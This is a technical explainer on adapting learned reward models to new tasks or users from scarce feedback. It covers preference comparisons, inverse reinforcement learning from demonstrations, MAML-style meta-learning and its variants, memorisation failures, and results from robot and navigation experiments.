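# Adapting learned reward functions to new tasks from little feedback: meta-learning and Bayesian optimisation

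## Learned reward functions and why target feedback is scarce

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number computed by a reward function. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to make the total reward, called the return, as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for slightly less in this total, with a reward *t* steps ahead weighted by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1. The agent may be a robot arm rewarded for pulling a drawer open, or a language model that receives a score for each response it writes.

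Engineers often prefer to learn a reward function from people rather than write one by hand. They fit a neural network, the reward model, to examples of what people want, and then train the policy to score well on it. This becomes difficult when the task or the person changes. A reward model for opening windows is wrong for doors, and one person's taste in chatbot answers is a poor guide to another's. The source tasks are the earlier tasks or people, for which plenty of feedback exists. The target task is the new one, and its label budget is the number of judgements, demonstrations or measurements that someone can collect for it. Meta-learning and Bayesian optimisation are two families of methods for working within a small label budget.

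### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

The simplest reward for a robot learning to open a door is one point when the door is open and nothing otherwise. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, point out that such a sparse signal gives the robot little to learn from, since it never opens the door early in training. The alternative is to give partial credit, for example for the angle of the door or the distance from hand to handle. Someone then has to combine several aims into one number and measure them. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, list the hardware that earlier robot projects needed to compute a reward: accelerometers to detect a door opening, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to follow objects.

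Hand-written rewards also go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on a benchmark's standard reward, and it reached the maximum score while hopping on one leg. When they replaced the written rule with 200 human judgements, the walker used both legs. For other tasks, nobody knows what rule to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where the rule would have to work from the robot's raw sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to collect.

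### Learning from comparisons

For each judgement, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Christiano and colleagues chose this format because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

The step from choices to a reward function uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Write *R(A)* for the sum of the model's rewards over clip *A*. The model's probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* is

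$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Only the gap *R(A)* − *R(B)* matters. Equal totals give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the difference in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Training then looks for the reward parameters that minimise the loss

$$L = -\sum \log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

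over all the pairs that people have judged. Suppose the model gives *A* a lead of 1. If the person did pick *A*, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if the person picked *B*, it adds 1.31, and the next update narrows the lead or reverses it. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use the same loss for language models, with two responses to one prompt in place of two clips.

Under the plain formula, errors are almost impossible when the gap in reward is large, but tired labellers still make them. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

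### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such recordings to a reward function that would explain them. Its most common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that an expert produces a trajectory τ (one complete run of states and actions) with a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

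$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the sum of $e^{R}$ over every trajectory that could have happened. A run whose return is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The expert need not be perfect, then, but large mistakes should be rare. The loss is −log *p*(τ), averaged over the demonstrations, which equals log *Z* − *R*(τ). It falls when the demonstrated runs score higher relative to all the runs that the expert could have made and did not.

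This short form is exact only when each action's outcome is certain. When outcomes are random, each trajectory's weight also includes the probability that the environment produces its transitions (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Both formulas use the same exponential rule, but Bradley–Terry has only two candidates in the denominator, which makes it much easier to compute. *Z* sums over every possible trajectory, so the usual method is to work out, at each update, how an agent would behave under the current reward and how often it would visit each state. The update then raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than this agent does, and lowers the others.

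### Transferring a reward, transferring a policy

A policy, the rule for choosing actions, can be transferred to a new setting unchanged. Transferring a reward function instead means using the same scoring rule to train a new policy, which takes more work but is more robust to change. The standard reason, given in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a learned policy unusable, while the description of what counts as success stays the same.

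In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the experimenters learned a reward for running forward from an intact simulated four-legged robot, then disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the old reward. The disabled robot came close to the expert's score in all five trials. *OPIRL* (2021) reports that policies copied directly from the ordinary four-legged robot, rather than retrained on a learned reward, failed to move forward in either of two changed environments, though they had been near-optimal in the original one.

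In these experiments, the goal stayed fixed and only the body or the surroundings changed. For a new task or a new person, the reward itself has to change, so a copied reward is only a starting point. Even so, adapting a reward model is often easier than adapting a policy directly. Hejna and Sadigh chose to adapt the reward because fitting it is ordinary supervised learning, whereas adapting a policy introduces the instability of reinforcement learning.

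### Different rewards, same behaviour

Two reward functions can differ in every number and still make the same policy best. This is policy invariance. It matters here because a learned reward does not have to match the true one, only to lead to the same behaviour. Take an agent that can push a door (reward 1) or wait (reward 0), and change the reward by tripling it and adding 5:

- before: push = 1, wait = 0
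- after: push = 8, wait = 5

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either, provided all runs have the same length. But if a run ends when the agent opens a door, a bonus of 5 per step rewards the agent for waiting instead.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. Assign each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), its potential, with zero for states that end the run, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* to

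$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every route from that state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the routes does not change. If standing beside the door has a potential of 10, the robot gains by walking up to it and loses by walking away, so it cannot profit from pacing back and forth. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a constant bonus in a task that never ends is a special case, with the same potential everywhere.

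Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that positive rescaling and potential-based shaping of a reward preserve the best policy in every environment, and that no other change is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, conclude that ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use.

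That condition may not hold after transfer. A reward model that scores only states and actions can absorb a shaping term that depends on where each action led in the source task. If an action leads somewhere else in the target task, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and Fu and colleagues show that the best policy can then change. A reward that works perfectly on the source task can therefore be misleading on the target, and a few target labels may not reveal the problem.

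### How scarce the feedback is

PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues, learns a reward from comparisons for one task at a time, without using source tasks. Hejna and Sadigh report that it needed 25,000 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to open a drawer. A program answered them by choosing whichever clip scored higher on the external reward, the true score for the task. Christiano and colleagues' human labellers took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that pace 25,000 answers would take 21 to 35 hours. Human answers are also noisier. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, they were mostly between half as useful as simulated answers and equally useful.

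Some tasks need fewer comparisons. About 700 were enough for nearly all the simulated movement tasks in the 2017 experiments, and Lee and colleagues taught an agent to backflip with 50. Drawer opening is harder because it comes in stages, and nobody can judge how well the arm pulls until it has learned to reach the handle. Hejna and Sadigh estimate that one can reasonably ask a person for around a hundred answers.

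With language models, feedback from each person is scarce. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models and rate the responses. They collected 8,011 conversations, a little over five per person. Cai and colleagues kept the 1,287 people with at least six conversations and set aside half of each person's data for testing, which leaves about three conversations, on average, for learning a person's preferences. Each conversation contains several rated responses, but after the first turn both candidates come from the same model and tend to be similar. PRISM is still among the better sources, because few datasets have what personalised preference learning requires, according to *PRISM-X* (2026).

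### Three costs

Each answer from a person costs little. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or £10.50 a participant. More money buys more labels when any labeller can judge the task, but not for a personal reward model, since nobody else can answer on a user's behalf and few users would sit through thousands of questions. Counting questions can also mislead, because some kinds take longer to answer than others. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore plots results against minutes of human time. Comparisons took longer to answer than simple labels but still produced considerably better agents after 20 minutes of human time.

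Demonstrations take more effort to collect because each one requires skill. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note that changing an object's weight or friction in a robotics lab is easy, but every recording needs a trained operator. Xu and colleagues call it impractically expensive to record demonstrations that cover, for instance, every type of door. Some behaviours are also too hard for people to demonstrate. For example, a person can recognise a good backflip by a one-legged robot but would struggle to control the robot through one.

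The remaining cost is testing a candidate reward, which requires no human labels but does require training a policy on it and looking at what the policy does. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model for the video game Pong sometimes captured avoiding lost points but not scoring them, and the agent settled into endless volleys. Training one Atari policy took about a day and $25 of computing at 2017 prices, close to the $36 for the labels. A method that halves the number of comparisons but needs several extra training runs may therefore save nothing. Maximum-entropy methods have to solve for the policy again with each update of the reward, so they incur this cost repeatedly.

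### Two strategies

One response is to learn more from the source tasks, so that the target task needs less feedback. Opening windows and drawers has a good deal in common with opening doors, so a reward model trained on many such tasks should need only a small adjustment for a new one. Meta-learning trains models to adapt in this way, on the assumption that the target resembles the source tasks. Its best-known form, MAML, searches for starting parameters from which a few updates on a new task give a good model.

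The other response is to choose target feedback more carefully. Bayesian optimisation does this when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources. It fits a statistical model that is quick to compute, often a Gaussian process, to the results so far, and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next evaluation. Villin and colleagues apply the same idea to demonstrations by letting the learner decide under which conditions the expert performs next. The learner first cycles through the available conditions to get a rough reward estimate, then repeatedly picks the one from which it expects to learn most about the parts of the reward it is still uncertain about. This matched the transfer performance of the methods they compared it with, using up to five times fewer demonstrations. The approach depends on the uncertainty estimate being roughly right while there are still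 few data.

Hejna and Sadigh present their work as a shift from asking better questions to using more data, but their algorithm does both. It starts from a reward model trained on earlier tasks, then picks comparisons on which several copies of that model disagree.

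## Training a starting point for fast adaptation

Hejna and Sadigh train their initial reward model with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML works for any model that learns by gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Each step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

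Joint training pools all the source tasks and minimises their average loss, whereas MAML optimises for a starting point from which a few training steps on one task lead to a low loss. These aims lead to different parameters when the tasks conflict. If half the source users like long answers and half like short ones, joint training produces a reward model that ignores length. A MAML starting point may also ignore length, but a few labels should be enough to make it favour either long or short answers.

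*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) shows the effect with sine waves of random height and phase. The waves average to zero everywhere, so a network trained on all of them jointly learns only to output a flat line. A network with the MAML starting point also outputs a roughly flat line at first, but after training on ten points from a new wave, it closely matches the whole wave.

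### One round of MAML

Write θ for the parameters of the starting point and *L*(θ, *D*) for the Bradley–Terry loss on a set of comparisons *D*. Training begins from random parameters and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a few source tasks at random. Hejna and Sadigh draw four at a time, and Cai and colleagues, who treat each person as a task, draw two.
2. From each task *i*, draw an adaptation set *A*ᵢ and a separate held-out set *B*ᵢ. Hejna and Sadigh put 32 comparisons in each.
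3. Inner loop: copy θ and train the copy on the adaptation set, for one or more steps of size α:

$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta, A_i)$$

4. Compute the loss of the adapted copy θᵢ on the held-out set.
5. Outer loop: discard the copies and move the starting point, with step size β, in the direction that would have lowered the sum of those held-out losses:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L(\theta_i, B_i)$$

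On the target task only the inner loop remains, with the target labels as the adaptation set.

The held-out set makes this a form of cross-validation. If both loops used the same comparisons, a starting point could score well by letting the copy memorise its 32 answers. Some published descriptions are inconsistent on this point. Hejna and Sadigh's formula uses one dataset in both loops, although their settings list two. Cai and colleagues' MAML pseudocode computes the held-out loss at θ instead of θᵢ, which would reduce the method to joint training, but their equations are correct.

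### What one label does to the weights

A simple reward model for chatbot answers might have two weights, one for how thorough an answer is and one for how plain its language is, with the reward being the weighted sum of these two features. If source users valued thoroughness but disagreed about plain language, the starting weights might be (2, 0). If a new user then prefers an answer that is one point less thorough and one point plainer than its rival, the preferred answer's features minus the rival's are (−1, 1). Its reward is therefore 2 lower, and the model gives this choice a probability of only 0.12.

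For a reward of this kind, one gradient step on one comparison adds

$$\alpha\,(1-P)\times(\text{winner's features}-\text{loser's features})$$

to the weights, where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. Surprising choices therefore cause large steps. With α = 1, two steps on the same label give:

| | Thoroughness weight | Plainness weight | Probability of the observed choice |
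|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| After one step | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| After two steps | 0.56 | 1.44 | 0.71 |

The model now predicts the user's choice, but updating on a single label has erased most of what it learned about thoroughness from the source tasks. The user may dislike thorough answers or may just strongly prefer plain language, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which. The update also damages predictions on other pairs. When two answers are equally plain and one is a point more thorough, the model now gives the more thorough answer a 0.64 probability of being preferred, down from 0.88.

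If each weight has its own step size, 0.1 for thoroughness and 1.9 for plainness, the probability of the observed choice rises as before, to 0.44 and then 0.71, because only the sum of the two step sizes matters on this pair. But the weights end at (1.86, 2.74), and the more thorough of two equally plain answers still has a 0.86 probability of being chosen. The two choices of step size therefore fit the same label equally well but give different estimates of the user's preferences.

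The outer loop can learn these step sizes along with θ, so engineers need not set them by hand. If source users rarely differ on thoroughness, moving that weight in the inner loop tends to raise the held-out loss, so the outer loop shrinks the weight's step size. *Directed-MAML* (Zhang, Yan and Liu, 2025) notes that a variant called Meta-SGD does this. Hejna and Sadigh also learn the step sizes, starting from 0.001.

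### The second-derivative term

The outer update depends on how the held-out loss changes when the starting point moves. A move changes where the inner step begins. It also changes the inner step itself, because the gradient is different at the new place. For a single inner step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, B_i) = \left(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta L(\theta, A_i)\right)\nabla L(\theta_i, B_i)$$

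The factor on the right is the ordinary gradient of the held-out loss at the adapted parameters. In the bracket, *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and ∇²*L* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian describes how the inner gradient changes with each parameter.

Suppose the same user's held-out set contains one choice between two equally thorough answers, and the user picked the one that was a point plainer. After one inner step with α = 1, the ordinary gradient would raise the starting point's plainness weight by 0.29β and leave its thoroughness weight unchanged. The full formula raises plainness by 0.26β and thoroughness by 0.03β. Raising the thoroughness weight helps even though this user seems to care about plain language, because it makes the choice in the adaptation set less probable under the model, so the inner step becomes larger and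 raises the plainness weight further. Through this term, MAML adjusts how the model will respond to labels as well as what it predicts before seeing them.

The software needs only the Hessian's product with a vector, which it can compute with one more backward pass through the network, without building the whole matrix. With several inner steps, the formula has one such bracket per step, and the program has to store the whole path of inner steps.

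### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML drops the second-derivative term, so the bracket becomes *I*. The program computes the held-out gradient at the adapted parameters and applies it directly to the starting point. In the example, this step changes plainness by 0.29β and leaves thoroughness unchanged. Finn and colleagues found that dropping the term made computation about 33% faster.

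Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler still. It trains a copy on one task for *k* steps and then moves the starting point a fraction ε of the way towards the result:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon(\theta_i - \theta)$$

With ε = 0.1, the two steps in the table above would move the starting weights from (2, 0) to (1.86, 0.14). Reptile uses no second derivatives and does not need to split each task's data. With *k* = 1 it is the same as joint training, so it is surprising that larger *k* produces a starting point that adapts quickly.

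Nichol and colleagues explain this by expanding each update as a series for small step size α and averaging over random batches of data, which leaves two terms. The first is the joint-training gradient. The second makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions, so that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on another, as adaptation from a few labels requires. In the shortest case (one inner step and a held-out gradient for MAML, two steps for Reptile), the weight of the second term relative to the first is 2α for full MAML, α for first-order MAML and α/2 for Reptile. The first-order methods therefore keep this effect but weaken it. More or larger steps strengthen it, although the series is accurate only while the number of steps times the step size stays small.

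How much this reduces accuracy depends on the problem. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) collected results on two standard image tests in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*. After seeing one example of each, a model has to tell apart 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters in the first test and five unfamiliar categories of photograph in the second.

| Method | 20 characters | 5 photo categories |
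|---|---|---|
| MAML | 95.8% | 48.7% |
| First-order MAML | 89.4% | 48.1% |
| Reptile | 89.4% | 50.0% |

The differences on the photographs are within the margin of error. Finn and colleagues suggest that common neural networks are almost linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives nearly zero. However, the shortcuts lose more than six points on the characters.

In a reward model, the Bradley–Terry loss is a further source of curvature. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the second derivatives of the loss are proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), so they approach zero as the prediction nears certainty and peak at *P* = 0.5. A starting point trained on conflicting tasks will often give probabilities near 0.5 on the comparisons that matter, so the dropped term may have a larger effect there than on the photographs.

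Theory also favours the full method. According to the review in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), MAML with suitable step sizes provably reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. Dropping the Hessian can forfeit that guarantee, though some variants that approximate its effect recover it. Zhang and colleagues add that first-order versions often converge more slowly. Many practitioners accept these drawbacks. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025), for example, uses Reptile because it performs about as well as MAML with less computation. However, *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that Reptile does not directly optimise for fast learning and may do somewhat worse in some settings.

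### Why a few steps act like a prior

Stopping after a few steps keeps the parameters close to where they began. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, relate this to a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one believes before seeing the data. Their exact result is for linear regression with squared error, which fits a weighted sum of inputs *X* to numerical targets *y*. There, *k* steps of gradient descent from θ end at precisely the parameters φ that minimise

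$$\|y - X\varphi\|^2 + (\varphi - \theta)^{\top} Q^{-1} (\varphi - \theta)$$

The first term measures misfit to the new data, and the second penalises distance from the starting point θ. The solution is the most probable φ given the new data, under a Gaussian prior centred on θ with covariance *Q*. MAML's outer loop then amounts to estimating the centre of that prior from the source tasks, which statisticians call empirical Bayes.

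With one parameter, the trade-off is easy to compute. If the loss has curvature *c*, each step leaves a fraction 1 − α*c* of the remaining distance to the best fit, and the matching prior variance is

$$q = \frac{(1-\alpha c)^{-k} - 1}{c}$$

For *c* = 1 and α = 0.1, one step corresponds to a prior variance of 0.11, five steps to 0.69 and twenty steps to 7.2. Taking more or larger steps therefore puts less trust in the source tasks. Using a separate step size for each weight allows this trust to vary between weights. In the chatbot example, the step size of 0.1 for thoroughness corresponds to a firm belief, and the step size of 1.9 for plain language to a loose one.

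Even in the exact case this is an odd sort of prior, because *c* depends on the inputs in the new task. The match is looser for Bradley–Terry comparisons. In the chatbot example, we can find the Gaussian prior, centred on (2, 0) and equally wide in both directions, for which the most probable weights after the user's choice equal the result of gradient descent. For one step with α = 1, its variance is 1.57, but it would be 1.24 if the user had picked the other answer. A genuine prior would have the same variance in both cases, because it is fixed before the user answers.

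For neural networks, Grant and colleagues claim only that early stopping acts as an implicit prior, and the adapted parameters need not be the most probable ones. The Gaussian interpretation is therefore a good guide to the effect of changing the number or size of the steps, but it does not measure the adapted reward model's uncertainty. Standard MAML returns a single set of parameters with no error bars. Grant and colleagues propose a version that accounts for uncertainty by fitting a Gaussian around the adapted parameters.

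Rajeswaran and colleagues make the prior explicit. Their method, implicit MAML, adds the penalty (λ/2)‖φ − θ‖² to the inner loss and trains to convergence, so λ directly controls the pull towards the starting point. It could also take a different value for each parameter. Pulling too strongly also does harm. Hejna and Sadigh report that pre-training occasionally over-regularised their reward model, keeping it too close to what it had learned from earlier tasks.

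### Steps, memory and data

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish adaptation speed, the progress per training step, from sample efficiency, the progress per example. When target labels are expensive, sample efficiency is what matters. A hundred extra gradient steps on a small reward model require almost no compute, so the reason to limit them is to keep the prior strong.

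The number of adaptation steps varies widely. Cai and colleagues take one step per person. Hejna and Sadigh take up to 40, stopping once the model predicts 95% of the collected answers correctly, and if it still falls short they continue with a different optimiser. After that many steps, the starting point is only a weak prior. But they restore it whenever new answers arrive and adapt again on all the answers so far, so the model does not drift further away with every session.

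Finn and colleagues found that their model, trained with one inner step, kept improving on sine waves when it took more steps, without overfitting the few points. According to the theory in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, inner steps should be smaller if the outer loop uses many of them. Zhang and colleagues list the step sizes and the number of steps among the settings that MAML users must tune carefully.

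Memory limits the number of inner steps during meta-training. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' test with a four-layer network, MAML's memory use grew in proportion to the steps and filled a 12 GB graphics card at about 16. Implicit MAML avoids this because its outer gradient depends only on where the inner loop ends:

$$\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla^2 L(\theta_i, A_i)\right)^{-1}\nabla L(\theta_i, B_i)$$

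An iterative solver approximates this product using at most about twice the memory needed to compute a single gradient, however long the inner loop runs. On the 20-character test, the better of two versions scored 96.2%, slightly above MAML.

Memory is a minor concern for Hejna and Sadigh's reward network, which has only three layers of 256 units, but it is a bigger problem for large models. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) notes that the original MAML experiments used networks of at most four layers, and describes a later variant that starts from a network already trained on a large dataset. Cai and colleagues take a similar approach with language models, building on a pre-trained reward model and adapting only a few weights for each person.

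Methods also differ in how they split comparisons between adaptation and held-out data. Hejna and Sadigh divide them equally, while Cai and colleagues use 10% for adaptation and hold out 90%. On a dataset of judgements about summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 comparisons per source user, that is 10 comparisons for adaptation and 90 held out. A small adaptation set matches the shortage of comparisons on the target task, and a large held-out set gives the outer loop a steadier signal.

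More labels per source task cannot make up for having too few source tasks. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, prove a bound for a version of MAML with random noise in its weights. With high probability, the error on new tasks exceeds the error on source tasks by no more than

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(K-1)}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right) C$$

where *n* is the number of source tasks, *K* is the number of held-out examples per task, and *C* grows mainly with the amount of information in the starting weights. With 10 tasks and 32 examples each, the bracket is 0.36. Raising the examples to 6,000 brings it down only to 0.24, while raising the tasks to 250 brings it to 0.17. For neural networks *C* is usually too large for the bound to forecast actual errors, but the comparison is still useful.

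Hejna and Sadigh's data come close to these numbers. They cover 10 kinds of robot task in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. A program could label that many because the source rewards were known. However, the bound assumes that tasks are drawn independently, and 25 versions of opening a drawer are not independent, so the effective number of tasks lies somewhere between 10 and 250.

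### When the model memorises the source tasks

MAML can also reach a low loss without learning to adapt. If the input reveals which source task it came from, one network can store the right answers for every source task and ignore the adaptation sets. Yin and colleagues call this memorisation. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it leaves the model able to handle new examples from the source tasks correctly, and the model fails only on new tasks.

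Their test case was judging from an image how far an object had turned from its standard orientation. The standard differed between objects, so the network needed the adaptation set to infer it for an unfamiliar object. During training, however, the network could recognise each of the 50 objects and recall its standard instead. On 15 new objects, MAML's mean squared error was 5.39, against 2.26 for a version that discouraged memorisation. The effect was larger on the 20-character test when every character kept the same label number in all tasks. MAML scored 7.8%, barely above the 5% expected from random guessing, while the corrected version scored 83.3%.

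Image classification methods usually shuffle the label numbers for every task, so that no single network can solve each task without using that task's labels. Reward models have no harmless equivalent. Reversing every answer in half the tasks would force the model to use the labels, but it would also train it to treat unusual preferences, such as wanting the drawer left shut, as likely.

Some reward data already contain suitable conflicts. Hejna and Sadigh leave the goal position out of what the model observes, so variations of one task look alike but differ in what earns reward. The model has to use the comparisons to find the goal, though it may still recognise which of the ten kinds of task it is facing without any labels. Opposite verdicts from different people on the same pair of answers have a similar effect. But when all users write their own prompts, as in PRISM, a user's topics and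 phrasing may reveal who is asking.

To reduce memorisation, Yin and colleagues add noise to the weights that the inner loop leaves unchanged and penalise the information those weights carry. This encourages the model to get task-specific information from the adaptation set instead. The penalty needs tuning, because too weak a penalty lets the model memorise and too strong a penalty leaves it with too little information to do the task at all. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, did not solve the problem.

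Training loss will not reveal memorisation, because in the orientation experiment the models that memorised had the lower loss. A simple check is to measure accuracy on the source tasks before the inner loop runs. If it is already high and adaptation barely improves it, the model is probably not using the labels. Hoppmann and Scholz describe a related failure, meta-overfitting, in which adaptation works well on the source tasks but not on new ones. Detecting it requires keeping entire tasks, or all the data from some people, out of the outer loop.

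## Adapting a reward function from a few demonstrations

A demonstration gives more information than a comparison because it shows a full sequence of states and actions, but it does not show why the expert chose them. Suppose an expert steers a robot along a dirt path to a building. The expert may prefer dirt to grass, may want to cross those particular places, or may be avoiding something beside the path. All three explanations fit the demonstration, but they predict different routes if the layout changes.

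Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning rules out some explanations of an expert's behaviour. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Under the maximum-entropy formula, however, that reward also makes every route equally likely, so it fits a purposeful expert badly. The formula is less effective at ruling out explanations that are too specific. Given only three demonstrations, a neural network can fit them by assigning a high reward to the exact squares the expert crossed. Xu and colleagues compare this to fitting a probability distribution to a handful of examples.

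Engineers used to avoid the problem by choosing a few relevant features by hand and learning one weight for each. That amounts to a strong prior, but someone has to design it for every kind of task. Meta-learning tries to learn the prior from source tasks instead.

### How MandRIL updates a reward

MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), by Xu and colleagues, applies MAML to demonstrations instead of comparisons and uses the maximum-entropy loss in both the inner and outer loops.

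Write *r*(*s*) for the network's reward in state *s*. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_s \left(\mu_\theta(s) - \mu_D(s)\right)\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s)$$

where μ_θ(*s*) is how often an agent that follows the current reward would visit *s*, and μ_D(*s*) is how often the expert visited it, averaged over the demonstrations. Suppose two routes to the goal differ in a single square, which is dirt on one route and grass on the other, and both squares have a reward of 0. The agent would take each route half the time, while the expert took the dirt. The difference in visits is −0.5 for dirt and +0.5 for grass. If each square had its own adjustable reward, one step of size 1 would raise dirt to 0.5 and lower grass to −0.5, and the dirt route's probability would go from 0.50 to 0.73.

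This update also changes the reward of other squares, because the network uses the same weights to compute the reward of every square. The features that the network already computes determine which squares change. If the network starts from random weights, the increase may spread to squares that have little to do with dirt. The outer loop tends to produce features that spread the increase to the squares that matter in the held-out demonstrations.

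### The cost of solving for a policy

To find μ_θ, the program computes the best policy under the current reward by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the run, and then calculates how often this policy visits each state. For each task, it solves for a policy once per inner step and once more for the held-out loss. Xu and colleagues used batches of 16 tasks, so one outer update takes 32 policy solutions with one inner step per task and 64 with three. An inner step that uses comparisons instead of demonstrations needs only ordinary passes through the reward network.

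The outer gradient is also more complicated. MAML differentiates through the inner step, which here depends on a policy, so computing the gradient requires working out how the expected visits change when the reward changes. In the two-route example, raising the dirt square's reward by a small amount δ increases visits to dirt by 0.25δ and reduces visits to grass by the same amount. Xu and colleagues' published derivation keeps only the effect of each state's reward on visits to that same state, so it would include the change for dirt but omit the equally large change for grass.

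Dynamic programming also requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. A grid of a few hundred squares meets these conditions, but a real robot arm does not. Adapting to the target task requires little computation, since it took at most 20 steps. Xu and colleagues found that performance kept improving up to 20 steps, even when they had trained with a single inner step.

### Two tests in navigation

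The first test world, SpriteWorld, is a grid of 400 squares, shown to the reward network as an image from above. Each task places three objects, drawn from a set of 100 images from the game StarCraft, on random terrain. One object is the goal and the other two are obstacles. An agent loses 8 points of reward for crossing an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. Xu and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 such environments, then gave it demonstrations of a new task with the objects in one arrangement. They then moved the objects and measured how much return an agent lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one.

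MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while a network trained from scratch needed about 20 to match it. Two other meta-learning designs, which took the demonstrations as an extra input instead of adapting by gradient descent, did well in the original arrangement but poorly after the objects moved. MandRIL also did better than every alternative on objects that had not appeared in training, though this test used only five such objects.

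The second test took place in simulated houses. In some tasks the agent had to reach an object or a room, and in others it had to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The reward network saw a first-person panorama in which each pixel carried a label for the type of object, such as a bed or a cup. Each run began with 30 random steps, because with a fixed starting place an agent could succeed by memorising the demonstrated route. There were 1,004 source tasks, and each target task came with five demonstrations. The success rates in houses absent from training were:

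| Method | Carrying | Navigation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 3.7% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Reward learned from scratch | 48.1% | 89.9% | 76.5% |
| Average-gradient pre-training, then adaptation | 38.3% | 89.7% | 73.3% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 4.3% | 34.6% | 25.3% |
| MandRIL | 56.3% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

MandRIL's rise from 25.3% to 82.6% is good evidence that it used the demonstrations and had not just memorised the source tasks. Average-gradient pre-training, a form of joint training, did worse than starting from scratch. This negative transfer also occurred in SpriteWorld. The same source data therefore helped or hurt depending on whether the training optimised for adaptation.

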